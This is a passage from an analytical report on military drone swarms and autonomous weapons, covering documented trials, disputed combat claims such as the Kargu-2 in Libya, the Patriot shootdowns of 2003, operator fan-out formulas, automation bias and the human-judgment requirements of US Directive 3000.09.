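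Radio traffic is one obstacle to bigger groups. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone exchanges data with every other, a group of three has three pairs, a group of eight has 28, a group of 25 has 300 and a group of 100 has 4,950. Designers can reduce the load by having drones send less data or communicate only with their neighbours, but each drone then has less information about the rest. In 2026, some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because of this problem.

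### What the UN panel said about Libya

Commentators often cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, as the first to have hunted people without human control. The claim comes from a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had attacked convoys and retreating fighters.

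By writing "or", the panel left open which weapon carried out which attack. A remotely piloted aircraft may have done much of the damage. The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes the weapons' programming, but it does not establish that a Kargu-2 found and struck a person in that mode.

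The panel named no victim of an autonomous Kargu-2 attack, gave no date or place for one, and published no data from a drone's computer. These gaps do not rule out such an attack. The panel was investigating breaches of the embargo, and its photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage were good evidence of one, because sending the drones to Libya would breach the embargo no matter how anyone flew them. The report does not describe the Kargu-2s as coordinating with one another, so even if one did attack autonomously, this would not be a case of swarm warfare.

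A later case in Ukraine is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software selected a target there near the end of the flight. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target. This account comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. In the wreckage of other Russian drones, Ukrainian experts had found small Nvidia computers but no antennas for remote control, which they took as a sign that those drones had flown autonomously. Unencrypted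 data from such a computer included pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

Most of the people who interpreted this evidence were Ukrainian or working with Ukraine, and Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. Data from other drones cannot prove what this one did. Still, the specialists examined wreckage from a particular explosion with a known date, place and victims, whereas the UN panel reported no such case for an autonomous Kargu-2 attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone appears to have been alone.

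### The British test bed and the AUKUS exercise

Britain's main swarm project has eight drones. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested two industry systems for it, one from BlueBear, owned by Sweden's Saab, and one from a group led by Applied Intuition. Forces News reports that a minister told Parliament the first phase ended in April 2026. By September, soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with the resulting test bed, and the Army planned more for 2026 and 2027.

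The drones' main task is reconnaissance, and Dstl mentions no weapons. Soldiers command the drones as a group. Dstl has not published how many operators the test bed needs, how often they intervened or how many objects the drones missed.

Britain had already flown a swarm of more than eight drones. In a two-week trial that Janes (2021) reported in January 2021, three operators managed 20 drones, which made more than 220 flights. BlueBear, then called Blue Bear Systems Research, also led that trial. Dstl's new claim in 2026 is that the technology is close to ready for use. Soldiers, who tolerate awkward software less than engineers do, now operate the test bed themselves.

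In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers tested drone swarms together on Salisbury Plain, under the technology-sharing part of the AUKUS defence pact. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), operators received an area and a mission profile and launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images.

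The drones described in the same article searched and helped to identify what they found, but there was no attack for which anyone had to select a target. The article says the drones were "autonomously picking out targets", which sounds like target selection, but a soldier who took part said the software was "pretty simple" and that its job was to search and report. The soldiers repeatedly checked what the drones had identified so that engineers could improve the recognition software, which struggled in woodland.

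Much of the exercise was about getting three countries' machines to work together. A British swarm sent images to a British server, which passed them to the American and Australian servers. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) adds that the three countries also had to agree on what a swarm may and may not do before it acts. That is harder than sharing images, since one ally might accept an order to attack that another would forbid. For 2027 the organisers want to mix real drones with simulated ones to match the size of a combat swarm. They can use simulated drones to test the operators' screens and the planning software, but not to find out whether a hundred real radios would interfere with each other.

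Ground swarms are further behind, since even a single vehicle has trouble with obstacles such as ditches. In an earlier Dstl trial, which the UK government described as a national first, one operator in a crewed command vehicle controlled three unmanned air and land vehicles that detected and classified threats. The European Defence Agency has been preparing different unmanned ground vehicles to cooperate in a mock combat operation. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, describes a small Arctic demonstration in February 2026 and a final one due in Italy that autumn. FFI calls its work a proof of concept and expects trouble connecting vehicles from different makers until companies adopt open standards.

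### A Swedish drone and a line on a map

In September 2026, the press reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it, though Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, noted that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software, and BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone. NATO's small contribution consisted of 100,000 euros from an accelerator for new companies, along with training and access to test sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026), which adds that NATO has not ordered the weapon.

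People drew the search area on a map, told the drone to look for an armoured engineering vehicle and pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and ranked the objects it found, with the engineering vehicle first. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds and without needing a radio link. A pilot stood by to take over. Only one drone flew, but a swarm could use the same software.

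The drone was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definitions, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group and software decided which object in the area was the vehicle to attack. The standby pilot put a person on the loop for the test, but might be unable to intervene in the heavy jamming that Scaleout designs its software for.

The boundary on the map was still a form of human control, and in one respect a strong one, because it works without a radio link. As long as the drone's positioning and the limit both work, it will not aim at a school bus outside the boundary, even if its software mistakes the bus for an armoured vehicle. On a test range where the organisers have placed every vehicle themselves, drawing the boundary comes close to choosing the target.

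The boundary does not protect anything inside it, so an operator who draws a larger one leaves more to the software. If there is one tractor in every square kilometre of farmland, and the software mistakes one tractor in 50 for a military vehicle, the chance of such a mistake in a square one kilometre wide is 2 per cent. A square five kilometres wide contains 25 tractors, and the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 40 per cent if the errors are independent.

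Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a formula that scores every detected object and sends the drone to the one with the highest score. Tom's Hardware treats the flight in that article as a separate test, so the settings may have been different. The highest-scoring object is not necessarily a lawful target. If the engineering vehicle has driven away, for example, a tractor may score highest. Requiring a minimum score would help. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold for resuming the chase of a target that the drone has lost from view, but does not give its value.

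According to the same article, when the target disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and looks for it there, but Scaleout does not explain what happens if the target has meanwhile left the permitted area. The boundary also depends on the drone knowing its own position. If its estimate is wrong by 200 metres, the boundary in effect shifts by the same distance. In the tests, the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but it calculated their positions from its own, and Scaleout lists drift in satellite positioning as a source of error.

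The boundary is therefore strongest when the area is small, the operator has just checked it and the mission lasts only minutes, as in the Swedish test. A drone that hunts for hours over a town would meet none of these conditions, even if its boundary were just as precise.

### America's drive for numbers

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to offset China's larger number of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon found about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal year 2024 and asked for a similar amount for 2025. The purchases included drone boats and the Switchblade 600 loitering munition.

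By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to press reports at the time. Some were expensive or slow to build, and different companies' products were difficult to integrate. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. A second part of Replicator, announced in 2024, was meant to protect bases against small drones.

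The Pentagon's Replicator program was mainly a way to buy drones quickly, and buying thousands of drones doesn't necessarily produce a swarm. In 2024 the Pentagon also hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of unmanned vehicles, but it has not published evidence of a swarm that size.

The next purchasing programme, Drone Dominance, aimed to buy simpler weapons in larger numbers. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' attack drones. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones after the first round at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 after the fourth at less than half that price. Skycutter, a small British company with experience in Ukraine, won the first Gauntlet in February 2026 with a score of 99.3, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*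 (2026).

If each drone needs its own pilot, the military will run short of pilots long before drones. Even Ukraine trained only about 5,000 operators in a year, according to RUSI. Through another programme, Swarm Forge, the Pentagon is looking for software that lets one person use several drones. In a test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets with armour-piercing warheads. American service members carried out the test, but most of the published detail comes from *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), a statement by Auterion, which supplied the software.

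Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports the company's account that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while software handled navigation, formation and guidance. That would make the drones semi-autonomous, provided the operator selected each target and not just a general objective. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said afterwards that using one pilot for each drone was "obsolete". Three drones on a test range are weak support for such a broad claim, particularly as Ukrainian crews had already been using groups of three in combat for more than a year.

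Scout AI, a Californian startup, claims that its system found and destroyed a target after someone typed a single command. According to TechSpot, a large AI model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and explosive drones. Whether the person or the models selected the target depends on how specific the command was. Because this was a company demonstration, it also doesn't show how often the system fails.

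### What China has shown

The best-documented Chinese work on swarms is a 2022 study in *Science Robotics* by a team at Zhejiang University, and it is not openly military. Ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest, each using its own camera and computer to avoid the bamboo and the other drones, without satellite navigation or a central controller. People set the task, and the drones planned their own paths. They carried no weapons, but a military swarm in a forest or a town would need the same skill.

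The larger numbers come from state companies and state media. In 2017, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced that it had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together. In 2020, one of its institutes showed a truck that could launch 48 loitering munitions from tubes. In January 2026, state television, citing researchers at the military's National University of Defense Technology, reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. It said the drones could divide tasks among themselves.

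Only state media support the 200-drone claim. It may well be true, since American researchers controlled 50 drones from one ground station as early as 2015. But "control" could mean anything from launching the drones on fixed routes to approving each attack, and the broadcast didn't make clear what the operator does during an attack. RUSI points out that some foreign alarm about Chinese swarms is based on pre-programmed light shows.

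### Saturation, mixed teams and swarm against swarm

The simplest tactic is saturation, which means sending more drones at once than the defenders can stop. If a gun needs five seconds to shoot down a drone and has each one in range for a minute, it can destroy 30 well-spaced drones as long as its ammunition lasts. If all 30 arrive together, it destroys 12 and the other 18 get through. RUSI thinks that dozens of drones attacking at once would quickly use up the ammunition of Arena, a Russian system that shoots down weapons approaching a tank.

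Armies have used large numbers of drones to overwhelm defences, but it has not been proven that these drones operated as swarms. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases with 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. The drones had autopilots and software that could recognise objects. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", but Ukraine's president said each drone had its own pilot. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, followed by a rapid advance. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but cites no evidence that the drones coordinated.

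Adding more drones also brings diminishing returns without good planning. RUSI reports evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones were less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacked software to plan them. A swarm could time its drones' arrivals and spread them over the targets, so that fewer would be wasted.

The biggest American trial with aircraft that adjusted to one another was the 2016 flight of 103 small Perdix drones. Three fighter jets released them, and the Pentagon said the drones made collective decisions and closed gaps in their formation. The trial is good evidence that a hundred drones can fly as a group, but it is little evidence of whether they can fight as one, because they attacked nothing.

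In a mixed team, different drones do different jobs. Swarmer's scout and bombers are the best example from combat. Janes reports that Auterion demonstrated a larger team in Munich in December 2025, with eight short-range attack drones and two longer-range scouts from three manufacturers. Another unmanned vehicle can also carry and launch the drones. RUSI reports that small drones launched from Ukrainian boats have destroyed expensive air defences, and that an American ground vehicle has launched 20 drones in a project on remote mine clearing.

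Dividing the roles makes the operator's work easier, because one scout's video can serve the whole team. But if the scout's camera shows a blurred shape and the operator mistakes it for a mortar, every bomber will go to the wrong place. When each pilot has a separate view, one of them may notice the error.

Fights between swarms have so far been mock battles and simulations. In April 2017, cadets from three American military academies flew up to 25 drones a side in California, but the shots were virtual. Researchers at China's Beihang University modelled defending drones on hawks that pick out the most vulnerable prey. In a simulated battle of five against five, the defenders reportedly destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. Neither exercise tested whether a real interceptor could hit a small object in wind and under jamming.

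Lockheed Martin claims to have gone further in September 2026, when it tested a system called CARI at an American exercise named T-REX. The defending drones formed a barrier in the air and moved it as an opposing swarm changed course. The barrier held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection, according to the company's account in the Romanian outlet Mediafax. Mediafax does not say how many drones flew on either side or how many attackers the barrier stopped.

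The table sets out who did what in each case.

| | Steers | Searches | Identifies | Selects | Engages | Can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2021 (combat; number undisclosed) | Undisclosed | Drones; division with people undisclosed | Drones; division with people undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Pasika (combat; number undisclosed) | Software, to the area and while circling | Undisclosed | Operator | Operator | Drones, on the operator's order | Undisclosed after the order |
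| Swarmer (combat; usually 3) | Software | Scout, in the operator's zone | Operator, probably with software's help | Probably the operator | Software | Operator, by a link that opens once a minute |
| Kargu-2 in Libya (disputed combat account; number undisclosed) | Undisclosed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| British test bed (trial; 8) | Software | Software | Undisclosed | No weapon reported | No weapon reported | No weapon reported |
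| AUKUS exercise (trial; up to 6) | Software | Software | Software, with soldiers checking | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| Swedish drone (trial; 1) | Software | Software, inside a set area | Software | Software, from a type set by people | Software | Standby pilot, if the link works |
| Swarm Forge (trial, company's account; 3) | Software | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Operator | Software, after the operator's authorisation | Undisclosed |
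| Scout AI (company claim; number undisclosed) | Software | Software | Software | Undisclosed | Software | Undisclosed |
| Chinese 200-drone swarm (state media) | Software, with one soldier in control | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No attack confirmed | Undisclosed |
| CARI (company claim; number undisclosed) | Software | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

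## How many drones can one person supervise?

The number of unmanned vehicles that one operator can manage at once, called the fan-out, depends on what the operator has to do. Keeping a vehicle on its route takes much less attention than deciding whether a van belongs to an army. In a US military trial, one trained person directed a swarm of about a hundred robots through a mock town, but no published trial shows one person checking that many robots' targets equally well.

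### The people behind an unmanned vehicle

In everyday service, each drone usually takes several people to run. A pilot and a sensor operator flew the American Predator, and the US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one in the air around the clock took 168 people, including mechanics and intelligence analysts. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* describes the normal arrangement of past decades as "many operators, many-joysticks, one-vehicle". The staffing burden is greatest for the Navy, because every operator and technician aboard a ship needs a bunk and meals, which require more crew.

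Software can take over part of this work. Ocean News describes a Pentagon demonstration in which three MARTAC drone boats patrolled in zigzags, each running recognition software. When one boat identified a mock enemy vessel, it alerted the others, and all three moved into formation around the vessel without anyone steering them. People still have to launch, fuel and repair such boats, and a fan-out figure does not include those people.

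### The Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of aircraft, boats and other vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces a competition for the necessary software, which opened on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one.

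Operators would give the Orchestrator orders by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted them to state the intended effect, the limits and the timing in plain language, without "clicking through menus". He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

That will be harder once the orders involve weapons. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the competition has five phases over six months, with later phases that include acquiring and engaging targets. A broad command, like the earlier example of an order to sink any hostile boat in a bay, would leave the software to select the targets unless the operator had to confirm each one. Some defence officials want generative AI, the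 technology behind chatbots, to translate commands but not control the drones. OpenAI, which is taking part through a partner, has limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and ruled out target selection.

The Pentagon had published no test results by 19 November 2026, although the planned six months were long over. It announced that day that the programme had advanced and that it would release the results when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each reduced the operator's workload. The evaluators have not said how many vehicles an operator handled or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

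In 2026, AeroVironment and Applied Intuition demonstrated a swarm of Mayhem 10 loitering munitions that divided up tasks set by a single operator. GSMinfo's *Один оператор — целый рой* ("One operator, a whole swarm") reports that the companies did not specify how many drones one person could control.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers have a simple formula for estimating fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed an equation from the same idea, and its common form is:

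Fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Suppose that a drone can fly for five minutes without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Five minutes is ten times as long as 30 seconds, so the fan-out is 1 + 10, or 11 vehicles. The operator deals with one drone while the other ten fly by themselves, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. If the drone could fly for ten minutes without attention, or if each intervention took only 15 seconds, the fan-out would be 21.

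In this example, the operator of 11 drones is busy every second of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would limit the operator to seven drones.

The formula also assumes that operators know how long they can leave a vehicle alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time the operator thinks it can. If the operator in the example trusts each drone for only two minutes, the fan-out falls from 11 to five, even though the drones are just as capable. Too much trust also causes delays, since a drone that gets stuck after five minutes will wait another five if the operator planned to check it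 after ten. When Perkins and colleagues tested their model, they found that the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

### What waiting does to the number

Vehicles don't ask for help at convenient intervals. If two need attention at once, one has to wait, and a vehicle may wait much longer if the operator hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

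Fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time))

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 30 seconds before the operator notices it, the divisor grows from 30 seconds to 90, and the fan-out drops from 11 to about four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured real waiting times by having 12 people, mostly officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones already had routes and targets. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Three people used each of four versions of the software. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and advice on avoiding them. The last armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the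 operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

When the waiting times from the hard session were put into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 per cent with the version that fired by itself and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easy session and 72 per cent in the hard one. They forgot to fire at a target, for example, or let a drone fly into a danger zone. A faster way to give commands would therefore have removed only a small part of the waiting.

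Each version had only three people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The experiment measured delays, not whether operators correctly vetoed bad attacks. But it shows why the simple formula gives an upper limit that real operators are unlikely to reach.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence for large swarms comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested small ground robots and drones in mock towns the Army uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" based on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which two trained commanders took turns running the swarm.

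The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, with symbols for the robots. Before each mission, the team drew up a plan in phases. The commander could start a phase or order a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software chose nearby robots with the right cameras and planned their paths. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

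The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of their thinking, speech, hearing and physical effort, and from a model of the visual work. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were in the overload range. The commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

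This result was better than earlier research had suggested. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that older studies, mostly of ground robots, had found that workload rose as the number of robots grew and performance often fell. Brief overload may do little harm. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites earlier research in which switching between light and heavy workloads could improve multitasking.

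A swarm with one commander can still need other people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work behind its swarm into five roles. The commander planned the mission and left it to the operator to give the swarm direct orders. A third role was to look after the robots' condition, and the other two were in the field. OFFSET also had few commanders, all specially trained, so it provides little evidence of how an ordinary soldier would do after a short course.

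Above all, OFFSET made targets easy to identify. Printed square codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and other objects, and a robot read each code and looked up its meaning in a table. A civilian's code could be hard to see, but it could not look like a fighter's code in the way that a farmer with a spade can look like a man with a rifle. The commanders showed that they could send a hundred robots to the right places, but they did not have to judge whether the robots had identified people correctly.

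### Six seconds for each target

Judging targets takes far more of an operator's time. Suppose that 20 drones each propose a target every two minutes. That makes ten proposals a minute, so for each one the operator has six seconds to look at the picture, check what is nearby, consider whether the target is lawful and decide.

Suppose 20 drones each send their operator a proposal every two minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. After ten minutes, the operator has checked only 20 of the 100 proposals received. To keep up, the operator must check less carefully, discard some proposals unseen or supervise no more than four drones. Better autopilots won't help, because the operator's time is spent checking proposals rather than steering.

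In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. The operator of the 20 drones could approve ten attacks a minute all day and still meet this standard, because each decision would get six seconds.

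One of ARI's sources is a 2017 laboratory study of driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people short clips of motorway traffic and asked them to reconstruct where the other cars had been. Accuracy on the cars' positions stopped improving once clips were about 7 to 12 seconds long, but judgements of their speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. The participants did not have to decide whether any car was a threat, so the study only weakly supports the claim that five seconds is enough time to judge a target. ARI calls the figure a minimum and says that operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

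### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although people were supposed to be in control both times. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and the system can fire its missiles automatically or on the crew's order.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path. The Patriot crew therefore saw what looked like a missile coming towards them. They sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

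A British military inquiry, published in 2004, found that several other things had gone wrong. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of challenge. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little contact with units that could see more of the airspace. The classification rules were too broad, since they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq might have had.

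According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, citing a 2017 report by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had long worked on Patriot. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the inquiry investigated this engagement in detail. It also makes the case more troubling, because a minute is 12 times the legal minimum that ARI proposes. The inquiry concluded that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had not practised recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

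The Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. On 2 April, the software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement, ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready, hitting a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot, Nathan White.

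Hawley, whom ARI quotes, wrote that the director "either did not know that, or he did not remember" what the order would do. The crew believed that a missile was coming and that they still had time to decide, but the director had already given the order that would fire their missiles. The new safeguard had put a person back into the sequence without ensuring that the person understood it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, even very accurate software can produce a dangerous share of false alarms. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the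 nine real missiles.

The people and machines in these trials and shootdowns divided the work as follows:

| | Steers | Searches | Identifies | Selects | Engages | Can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARTAC boats (demonstration) | Software | Software | Software | Software, for a mock interception | No attack | Undisclosed |
| Mayhem 10 (company demonstration) | Software | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
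| Four simulated drones, veto version | Software, on routes the operator can change | Nobody; the mission plan lists the targets | Nobody; the plan does this too | People, beforehand | Software | Operator, within 30 seconds |
| OFFSET swarm | Software | Software, where the commander or plan sends it | Software, from printed codes | Commander, through plans and tactics; some responses automatic | Robots, with simulated effects | Commander, while the link lasts |
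| Patriot and the Tornado | Missile guides itself | Radar | Software; crew sent a challenge | Crew, relying on the software's label | System, on the crew's order | Crew, before launch |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Missile guides itself | Radar | Software | Software | System, once the launchers were ready | Crew, by keeping the launchers on standby |

### Does supervision become rubber-stamping?

ARI argues that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and that operators end up approving whatever the machine proposes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which time pressure makes worse. The Tornado case fits this description well. The crew had reason to doubt the software, since missiles of that kind were an unlikely threat from Iraq, but their training had taught them to trust it.

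The F/A-18 case fits less well. The director may have trusted the false track, but he did not approve an attack. He misunderstood what his order would do, and a more sceptical person could have made the same mistake with a confusing control.

People also make fatal errors by disregarding correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but under stress some of the crew believed it was descending towards them to attack.

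*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the broadest experiment on automation bias in a military task, found that the bias varies a great deal between people. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded.

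People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described also made a difference. These results contradict the idea that everyone obeys the machine. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they were not under fire or handling ten proposals a minute.

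A high approval rate does not prove that an operator is rubber-stamping targets. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. An operator who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 per cent and allows 20 wrongful attacks. A careful operator who catches 15 of the errors, and rejects nothing else, has a rate of 98.5 per cent and allows five. To tell the two apart, an army would have to insert known errors into exercises run at combat speed and count how many its operators catch.

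The evidence supports a narrower claim than ARI's, that supervision can become a formality when operators are short of time, lack independent information and have learned to trust the system. This isn't inevitable, but an operator's presence is no evidence that the supervision is more than a formality.

### What might help operators

Training is the most obvious remedy. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who knew the most about AI were not the most prone to automation bias, which suggests that education could help. But the researchers only measured that knowledge and did not teach it, so the experiment cannot show what a course would achieve. According to the Tornado inquiry, the crew were fully trained but needed practice with false alarms. The F/A-18 case suggests that operators should also rehearse what each command does in each mode.

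Better displays might help operators notice problems sooner. The virtual table at Fort Campbell let commanders see a building's walls and upper floors, which a flat map would have hidden. But extra help on the screen can distract. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people who received warnings and advice about their schedule became so absorbed in improving it that they lost track of the drones and struggled to manage even four. To help operators judge targets, a display would have to show the evidence behind a proposal, such as the original picture and whatever else is nearby, which even a good display of the drones' routes does not show.

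Approving attacks by group leaves the operator with fewer decisions. If the ten proposals in a minute all concern vehicles in one military column, the operator could spend the whole minute on a single decision. But if a bus full of refugees has joined the column, one hasty approval could cover the bus as well. OFFSET's commanders gave orders to groups of robots, and soldiers do the same with the British test bed. This is good evidence for group control of movement, but neither was a test of group approval of attacks.

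Limits set in advance rely least on the operator's attention during the attack. The Tornado inquiry provides some evidence for them, because tighter classification rules might have kept the software from labelling the aircraft as a missile. The people who write such rules have hours or weeks to think, and colleagues can check their work. But no one can foresee everything that will enter the area, and rules that are too tight will let real attackers through.

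Commanders could also limit how many proposed targets reach each operator. If each check took 30 seconds, one person could barely keep up with 20 drones that each proposed one target every ten minutes.

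## What do American rules require of the human operator?

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before the armed forces may use them. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, limit how many drones one person may supervise, or set a minimum time for checking a target.

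Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and cannot do. Since 2023, the controls have also had to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform itself. Such controls might have saved the pilot of an F/A-18 in 2003. A Patriot battery shot the plane down when an officer who meant only to ready the launchers caused them to fire.

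### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

Suppose a company wants to sell the Pentagon a version of the harbour patrol boat from the earlier examples that chooses its own targets with nobody watching. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive would require three senior officials to approve the boat before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding.

Formal development usually begins after engineers have finished a preliminary design. At that point, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, examine the design and the plans for testing it. They have to verify that people can exercise judgment in planning an attack and using the boat. They also check that the boat will stay within the commander's limits on time and area, and that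 its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They need a preliminary legal review as well.

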